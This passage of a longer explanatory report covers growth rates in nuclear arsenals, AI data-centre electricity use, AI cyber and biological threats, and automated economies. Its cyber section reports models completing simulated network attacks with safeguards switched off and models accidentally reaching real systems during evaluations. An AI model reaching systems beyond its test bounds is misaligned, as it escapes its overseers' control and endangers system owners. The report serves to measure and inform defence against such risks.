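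The recent yield figures are the least certain. Wellerstein estimated in 2021 that the American arsenal alone held around 2,000 megatons, as much as the Ban Monitor now gives for all nine nuclear states. The Ban Monitor's lower figure is more plausible, because the official American total was already down to 2,375 megatons in 1994 and the country has retired about two-thirds of its warheads since then. At an average of about 200 kilotons, the remaining 3,700 would hold some 750 megatons. The steep drop after 2005 in the table is partly due to differences in method, because the earlier rows seem to include retired warheads and assume higher yields.

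### Why arsenals shrank

Better accuracy made large yields unnecessary. To destroy a hardened target such as a missile silo, a warhead must produce a strong enough blast at the distance by which it misses. By the cube-root rule, halving the miss distance cuts the required yield to an eighth, so a 125-kiloton warhead can replace a one-megaton warhead. Smaller warheads were also lighter, so a single missile could carry several and aim each at a different target. The average yield of American weapons fell from more than a megaton to just above 200 kilotons, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

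American total yield fell by 58% between 1960 and 1972, before any treaty limited the size of arsenals, so treaties had little to do with this early decline. The decline also did not make the United States less able to fight a nuclear war. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because modern forces are far more capable.

Treaties contributed more to the fall in warhead numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) credits three: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002. But most of the decline came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, but START took effect only in December 1994. The Department of Energy attributes the retirements to unilateral commitments as well as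 treaties, and better relations with Moscow probably made both possible.

Dismantling nuclear weapons is slower than building them. At its fastest, the American stockpile grew by about 5,000 weapons a year, while the National Academy of Sciences judged in 1997 that dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 a year was feasible. The United States has since fallen well below that rate, dismantling only 711 warheads in the three years to September 2020, when about 2,000 retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled.

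### The latest direction

The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The total was 12,187 at the start of 2026, including 2,442 retired warheads. The number available for use fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, to 9,745. At the average growth rate since 2017, it would double in about 125 years, and at last year's rate, in about 47.

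Some of last year's rise may not be real growth, because Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the increase in their Russian estimate partly to new information about existing forces. They expect the number of new warheads entering stockpiles each year to soon exceed the number dismantled, which would make the total start rising too.

China has the largest sustained build-up. Its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in 2025, a rate that would double it in 21 years. In 2022 the US Department of Defense forecast that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would require a doubling time of six or seven years. India, North Korea and Pakistan are also adding warheads, Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260, and France has announced an increase. Russia and the United States still hold 83% of the world's usable warheads.

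### Compared with energy use

The world's energy supply is about 600 exajoules a year, which matches the energy of the Tsar Bomba every three hours and that of the Hiroshima bomb about every three seconds. All the usable warheads together hold about 8.5 exajoules, or five days of that supply. The total yield of warheads peaked in 1974 at 27,000 megatons, less than half of that year's energy supply.

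Nuclear power stations release several times as much energy every year as all those warheads contain. A warhead is dangerous because it releases its energy suddenly, as TNT does, and because it can be delivered to a target.

The Soviet Union's position in 1961 shows how much delivery matters. It had just set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, but it had almost no intercontinental missiles in service and could not credibly threaten the American mainland. The United States had smaller bombs but many times more of them, and it kept a good number at bases around the Soviet borders.

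Since 1974, world energy use has roughly doubled, while the total yield of nuclear weapons has fallen by around 90%. A government can increase or reduce its arsenal without much effect on the energy supply.

### Arms control since 1945

The table shows how large arsenals had become when each of the main attempts to control them was made.

| Year | Measure | Warheads in the world | US total yield (megatons) |
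|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (rejected) | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | more than 30,000 | 15,977 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | about 38,000 | 11,838 |
| 1972 | First US–Soviet limits on missiles | 44,000 | 8,532 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | about 70,000 | 4,882 |
| 1991 | START | 56,200 | 3,796 |
| 2010 | New START | more than 20,000 | – |
| 2026 | New START expires | 12,187 | – |

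Efforts to control the bomb began almost at once. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations, and the plan failed within months.

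Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) had anticipated this difficulty in *The Absolute Weapon*, completing a draft four months before Baruch spoke. In its introduction, Frederick Dunn pointed out that any agreement would have to be voluntary, yet the more states kept their word, the more a state could gain by cheating. He wrote that inspection was the only familiar safeguard that seemed promising, but it would have to be almost infallible, because states that merely suspected it could fail might secretly build bombs as a precaution. Dunn did not consider the problem hopeless, since states had kept most of their treaties, but he thought arms limits worked only when they suited the politics of the time.

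Between the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the first treaty in 1963, the number of warheads doubled almost twelve times. It then doubled only about once more before peaking in 1986. By 1963, the total yield of the American arsenal was almost 90,000 times its 1946 level, though it had already passed its peak.

A voluntary pause in testing from late 1958 to 1961 did not slow production, and the American stockpile tripled from 7,345 warheads to 22,229. The 1963 treaty, which followed a record 178 tests in 1962, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but did not limit stockpiles. France and China refused to sign it. Olson's *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* finds that the treaty moved tests underground without reducing their number. It did reduce fallout, and levels of radioactive strontium in milk fell by more than half within five years.

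The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Five states had openly tested them by then, and nine have them now. The treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no limits or deadlines. The number of warheads worldwide had grown by about a quarter since the test ban, and it grew another 16% before the next agreement in 1972.

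The 1972 agreements froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. They did not limit warheads per missile, and the world total of warheads rose by 60% in the next 14 years. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and START was the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads by the treaty's counting rules.

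New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. President Trump declined President Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wanted a deal that also included China. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The association calls the dialogue useful but far from enough, since the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a similar one since 2010 without tangible results.

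No negotiations were under way in early December. The Kremlin's spokesman said a replacement would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Arms Control Association proposes that the five powers freeze the size of their forces in the meantime and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The United States has about 1,770 warheads deployed and 1,930 in reserve, so it could in principle double its deployed force without building new warheads, if its missiles and bombers had room.

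## Electricity for AI data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Their use will probably double by about 2030, and the part used for AI is growing much faster than the rest. Yet data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity and about 0.3% of its energy supply, so their growth has so far added little to the growth of world energy use.

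### From chips to the grid

Most of the computation in an AI data centre runs on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers mount them in servers with memory, ordinary processors and networking equipment, and operators stack the servers in racks. By 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

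*AI energy use*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts GPUs at about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. Other server parts, networking and cooling use the rest. Engineers measure the overhead from cooling and other non-computing uses by dividing a site's total electricity use by that of its computing equipment. The IEA (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, gives ratios of 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites and 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large ones. Lowering the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of the electricity, but leaves little more to save because the ratio cannot fall below 1.

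A site's power capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), is the most it can draw at any moment. Its energy use also depends on how hard it runs and for how long:

energy use per year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × average share of capacity in use

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would use 263 TWh a year at full power. The IEA's projections imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025. The second figure is lower partly because much of the capacity opened during the year and partly because sites rarely run at full power. The two organisations may also count different sites as AI. The grid must still be able to supply the full capacity, and an AI site's load can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second.

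### AI's share of data-centre demand

| Data centres | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | about 150 | 465 | 3.1 |
| All others | about 335 | 485 | 9.4 |
| Total, April 2026 projection | 485 | 950 | 5.2 |
| Total, November 2026 projection | 485 | about 1,000 | 4.8 |

The IEA published the April projection, and the split for 2025 follows from its statement that AI-focused use will slightly more than triple by 2030. The higher total comes from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). It assumes that governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Only the November figure gives a doubling in under five years, but it is a round number, so the difference between the two projections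 may not mean much.

AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of accelerators, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Their use rose by about 50 TWh, out of a rise of roughly 70 TWh for all data centres. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would double every 1.7 years, so the IEA expects growth to slow considerably. The figures for AI-focused sites leave out the electricity that ordinary data centres use to run some AI.

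World electricity use grew by 3% in 2025 to 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres added 70 TWh, about a twelfth of the increase. That equals 0.25 EJ, or 0.04% of the world's energy supply, which grew by 1.7%. If fossil-fuel power stations had generated all 70 TWh, their fuel would have been only about 0.13% of the supply. Without any growth in data centres, the doubling time of world energy use would have been 42 to 45 years instead of 41.

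*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* considered electricity demand growing by 15% a year. For AI to raise growth to that rate in a single year, data centres would have to expand to about eight times their present size.

Data centres can still have a large local effect. They already use 20–30% of the electricity in some of the states and cities where they cluster.

AI could affect energy use more through economic growth than through the electricity it consumes. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to the economy could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. That would be 6 to 24 EJ based on today's supply, compared with the 1.7 EJ that all data centres now use. But the IEA also estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 EJ by 2035 if industry and other users adopted them widely, so the net effect could be to increase or reduce energy demand.

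### The largest sites and training runs

A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, and a large AI site can draw more than 100 MW, according to the IEA. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the computing equipment at the largest AI site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is fewer than three doublings, which is little evidence for a trend. The capacity of the largest site can also grow faster than total demand if companies concentrate their chips in fewer, larger sites.

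Some plans would continue the trend. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Stargate's American sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029.

Training creates a model from data, and the largest training runs use many thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train a leading model has been doubling every year. Almost all of the increase comes from using more GPUs, because power per GPU has risen by only a few percent a year.

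A simpler comparison gives slower growth. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 to track the largest training run to date, which drew over 100 MW. That is about twenty times as much as the training of GPT-3 drew in 2020, or a doubling every 17 months over about six years. The result depends heavily on the two models compared, and the data may miss larger runs because developers reveal little about their newest models.

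Even the largest training runs use little energy compared with the whole data centre sector. A run that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 0.24 TWh, about one two-thousandth of what data centres use in a year. Most of AI's electricity now goes to inference, or running trained models for users.

### Why computing grows faster than electricity use

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the amount of computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. That is a doubling every 5.6 months, about twice as fast as the power for training runs. Four things determine how much computation a run performs:

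computation = power × calculations per joule at peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × length of run

If power doubles in a year and better chips perform 1.4 times as many calculations per joule, computation rises 2.8-fold. Better use of the chips and longer runs must account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. These rates come from different periods, so the breakdown is approximate. At these rates, computation would grow about 85-fold in three years and power eightfold.

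The energy used per training run has probably grown faster than the power, because runs have also become longer. A run that lasts twice as long at the same power uses twice the energy.

Better software adds to these gains. According to research cited by the IEA, the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. The IEA also reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that a median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, after a 33-fold reduction in twelve months.

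Ordinary chat explains little of the growth in demand. Ten billion queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Video generation, long reasoning and multi-step tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Lower costs also encourage people to use AI more, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The IEA notes that AI companies have not disclosed how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses.

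### When data centres might reach 10% of world electricity

Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, so their share would have to grow 5.9-fold to reach 10%. That is about 2.6 doublings of the share, which grows more slowly than data-centre demand because the world total is growing too:

years = ln(10 / 1.7) / [ln(1 + data-centre growth) − ln(1 + world growth)]

The dates below assume that world electricity use grows by 3.6% a year throughout. The IEA forecasts that rate up to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

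| Assumed growth in data-centre demand per year | First year above 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2055 |
| 14.4% (950 TWh in 2030) | 2043 |
| 15.6% (1,000 TWh in 2030) | 2042 |
| 17% (the rate in 2025) | 2040 |
| 30% | 2033 |
| AI-focused sites 25%, others 8% | 2040 |
| AI-focused sites 50%, others 8% | 2033 |

The IEA's two projections for 2030 differ by 50 TWh, which moves the date by only a year. The assumed growth after 2030 affects the date far more. The row with AI-focused sites at 25% roughly matches the April projection but gives 2040 instead of 2043, because the faster-growing sites become a larger part of the total.

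A date of 2033 looks too early. At 30% growth, data centres' annual electricity use would have to rise by about 910 TWh in 2033 alone, equivalent to 104 GW of average power. The most advanced sites now cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so the new capacity would cost over $4 trillion, compared with the $715 billion that leading data-centre companies plan to invest in 2026. Costs could fall, but equipment would also have to become available much faster.

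The IEA names several bottlenecks:

- **Grid connections:** developers can wait five to ten years in many places.
- **Power equipment:** transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines about five.
- **Chip packaging:** the final stage of chip production, in which manufacturers enclose a chip and connect it to power, held back supply in 2025.
- **Memory:** prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Present production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to open.

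During a five-year wait for a turbine, the size of the largest sites would double six times at its recent pace, while total data-centre demand would double only about once. The waits therefore hinder a few giant sites much more than they hinder steady growth across the sector.

Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating their own power from gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such capacity by 2030, but developers must build 30 to 70% more than a site needs to make its supply reliable, and they face the same queue for turbines. Epoch AI researchers, however, argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people thought.

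The IEA considers its high projection less likely in the near term because of these limits, but says growth could be faster after 2030 as they ease. Around 2040 seems the most reasonable date in the table, although it requires about fifteen more years of fast growth, and coal stopped following Henry Adams's rule after about ten years.

### Past forecasts of demand

Requests to connect to the grid are a poor forecast of electricity use, even though developers make them for specific projects. In Texas, the queue of large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, doubling about every seven months. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. If all the projects in the queue ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,000 TWh, four times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA warns that developers may build only a limited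 share of such projects.

Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook*.

Older forecasts were both too high and too low. Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* in 1999 that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within ten years. By 2010 American data centres used about 2%, and all other computers and networks used far less than the other 48%. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that data centres worldwide did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity, for a total of about 205 TWh. Servers had become more efficient, and work had moved from small server rooms to large, well-run sites.

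Extending that flat trend to 2025 would have given about 216 TWh, less than half the actual figure. Part of the gap may come from differences in method, but AI also brought a new kind of demand just as some of the easiest energy savings were running out.

The IEA's forecasts have so far held up better, though over a short period. In an earlier outlook, the agency called all such projections "tentative" and gave a range of 170 TWh for possible growth by 2030, according to Latitude Media. That range now looks too narrow, since data centres added 70 TWh in 2025 alone. The agency's 2025 report projected 945 TWh for 2030 in its central case and about 1,250 TWh, roughly three times the 2024 level, in its high case. In April 2026 the agency raised the central figure slightly, to 950 TWh. Growth in 2025 matched its expectations, but this is an easy test of a projection to 2030 because most of that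 year's new sites were already under construction.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by an electricity research institute and Epoch AI, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, which may prove too high. If 100 MW is the right figure for the largest run in August 2026, doubling every year would give only about 2 GW by the end of 2030. Reaching 4 GW would require doubling every ten months, the recent pace of the largest sites, and reaching 16 GW would require doubling every seven months.

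## How fast AI is adding to cyber and biological threats

The length of the hacking tasks that leading AI models can complete by themselves doubled about every five months between late 2024 and early 2026, and newer models have exceeded that trend. AI also helps with biological work, but nobody has a reliable figure for how fast that help is growing. In both fields, people worry more about how much harm a small group could do, and how cheaply, than about bigger explosions.

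Unlike a nuclear bomb, malicious software needs no rare material, and copying it costs almost nothing. A virus that passes between people spreads without further effort by the attacker. For these threats, the number of people capable of an attack matters at least as much as the size of a single attack.

### The vulnerable world and the "law of mad science"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

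Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long. Millions of people could then have made a bomb, and the few who wanted to use one would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half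 that lasts over a decade.

An attack that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if they produce a pathogen that can kill billions, a single successful group is enough to threaten civilisation.

The argument can be put as a simple product:

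expected attacks per year = people able to attack × share of them who try in a given year

Suppose that each year, one in ten million people able to carry out an attack attempts one. With 1,000 able people, there would be one attempted attack every 10,000 years on average, and with 100 million there would be ten a year. Growing from 1,000 to 100 million takes 16.6 doublings, which would take 83 years if the number of able people doubled every five years, but only 17 if it doubled every year.

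Researchers can partly measure the first term by testing how much skill, time and money an attack needs. The second is almost impossible to measure, because such people are very rare and one successful attack could inspire others. Researchers also can't check in advance whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves that question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains none. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction this easy, and warns against relying too heavily on stronger government as the remedy.

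Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expressed the same idea as a rate when he joked that the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by a point every year and a half. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes the joke, and its title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

Taken literally, the joke implies a doubling time that lengthens as the minimum IQ falls. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum fell from 160 to 145, the number of people above it would rise about 43-fold in 22.5 years, doubling about every four years. A fall from 130 to 115 would also take 22.5 years but would raise the number only about sevenfold, doubling it about every eight years.

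IQ is also the wrong thing to measure. Readers discussing the joke on Schneier on Security (2015), a computer security blog, gave two reasons. One said they could probably have learned online how to build a nuclear bomb, but could not have obtained the materials. Another noted that an attacker can buy ready-made parts of an attack from specialists, as criminals already do with malware, so money and contacts may matter more than intelligence. To test part of Yudkowsky's idea, researchers can measure whether people with a given amount of training and money can do more with AI than without it.

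### Task length as a measure of cyber ability

Success rates are the simplest measure of hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. The success rate doubled more than twice in that time, but it can double only once more on the same tasks because it cannot exceed 100%.

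The institute, part of the British government, therefore also measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time. The model may work much faster or slower than the expert.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the test, in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of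 16 minutes under these conditions.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, which tested models with help from ten security professionals, found that the doubling time had shortened since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the broader skill of software engineering in the same way.

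| Estimate | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | – | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2 times |

The newest models in the institute's May results were well ahead of even the revised trend. Going from a time horizon of 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Yet within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. The institute could not tell whether this was a single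 jump or the start of a faster trend.

These tasks are too few and too short to settle the matter. Only six are long, and the institute has timed few experts on those six. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

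A doubling time of 4.7 months is about the same as that of the American nuclear arsenal's total yield between 1953 and 1956. But the comparison is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can manage a two-hour task is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can manage a one-hour task. The danger might increase only slightly until models can carry out a whole attack, and then increase a lot.

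### Attacks on simulated networks

The institute tests models on whole attacks against cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved.

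The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no route planted by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

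Steady progress could produce a change from no successes to complete success, even though such a change looks like a jump of the kind that nuclear weapons made. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the attacker has one try at each. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time, but raising the rate for each step to 99% raises the rate for the whole attack to 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but tests of whole attacks will still tend to show little progress and then a great deal.

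The result is also a limited guide to real attacks, because OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The $50 covers only a successful run under these conditions. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

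### AI and biological risk

Sandbrink (2023) describes two ways AI could increase biological risk. Language models can explain existing knowledge to people with little training, so they mainly affect how many people could cause harm. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, mainly help skilled scientists and could make a single attack more harmful.

Language models already outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, according to technology news site DIGIT's summary of the institute's trends report.

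Controlled studies, which compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, have found smaller effects. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.9 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

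A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested 153 novices on practical laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI completed all the tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the combined results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the margin of error runs from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

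The trial and the institute's finding can both be right. Novices may succeed at single steps with AI's help and still rarely finish a long sequence, just as a hacking model can complete most steps of an attack and still fail. The trial is better evidence of what novices can do than a knowledge test is, but it used models that are now more than a year old, so it may understate how much current models help.

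None of this evidence yields a doubling time. Scores on knowledge tests have a ceiling, and researchers don't know how much real ability a high score reflects. Laboratory trials measure something closer to real ability, but each one takes months and many volunteers, so researchers cannot repeat it for every new model. The existing studies also used different tasks and kinds of people. If a second trial had margins of error as wide as those of the 2026 trial, researchers could distinguish growth from chance only if the change were very large. Cyber researchers, by contrast, can run hundreds of harmless tests on a new model within days.

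Trials with novices would also miss the help that AI gives to governments, because governments already have laboratories and trained staff. Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that people can engineer things worse than anything in nature, and that AI could help even a state such as Russia do so.

### Attacks outside the tests

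Recorded attacks did not keep pace with the rapid growth in cyber ability for most of that period. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer of 2026, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks by late September. AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did accidentally reach real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

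On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

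Japan saw a sharper increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level, which implies a doubling time of about two months.

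The doubling time of reported incidents does not measure how fast cyber ability is growing, because the number of incidents depends on how many people choose to attack, how well their targets are protected, and how many victims notice and report a breach. One flaw in a widely used product can lead to hundreds of reports. The theft of a small customer list and the shutdown of a hospital each count as one incident. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

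Incident counts can understate the threat as well as overstate it. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, they had grown about 25-fold by September 2026, when officials still saw no matching rise in attacks. Casualty rates similarly understated improvements in artillery, because armies spread out as guns improved. The counts do show that attackers have started to use abilities that until recently appeared mainly in tests. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. It also predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

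### What holds the harm back

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and many probably already do, given the record number of security fixes, though a fix protects only those who install it. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can let an AI system act unsupervised and accept its mistakes, while a company cannot easily let one change the systems its business depends on. AI systems that defend networks on their own are not yet mature enough to rely on.

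Biological attacks face physical limits that cyberattacks do not. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the low completion rates in the 2026 trial suggest that instructions alone do not supply the skill. Governments can also restrict access to some of what an attacker needs. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Such controls would work less well against a government that wanted biological weapons.

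Developers can also restrict a model's abilities. The public versions of GPT-6.2 Astra have safeguards that the institute's test version lacked. But such safeguards mostly just delay access to those abilities. If they halved a model's time horizon, later models without them would make up the difference in 4.7 months at the February rate.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the model failed twice as much of the test. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement, probably because hacking relies heavily on general skill in programming and reasoning. Moonshot has since published the model's weights,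 the numbers that determine how it behaves, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the missing material.

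## Projections for a fully automated economy

If machines did all the work, including building more machines, industrial output could double about once a year, according to several recent estimates. Industrial output now takes decades to double, and the fastest recorded doubling of world energy use took 16 years. The estimates cover how fast physical production could grow after full automation, not whether or when full automation will happen.

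### Growth without a fixed workforce

A factory owner today gains little from buying twice as many machines without people to run them. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is one reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the mental work people do at a competitive cost. Binder expects AGI to be able to control robots too. Since factories can make robots, the workforce could then grow as fast as any other equipment.

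Growth in such an economy depends on how quickly its capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) can make more capital. Suppose $100 of capital produces $100 of goods a year. Materials and energy use up $40, and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $50 becomes new capital, which starts producing at once. Capital then grows at a continuous rate g of 0.5 a year:

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.4 years

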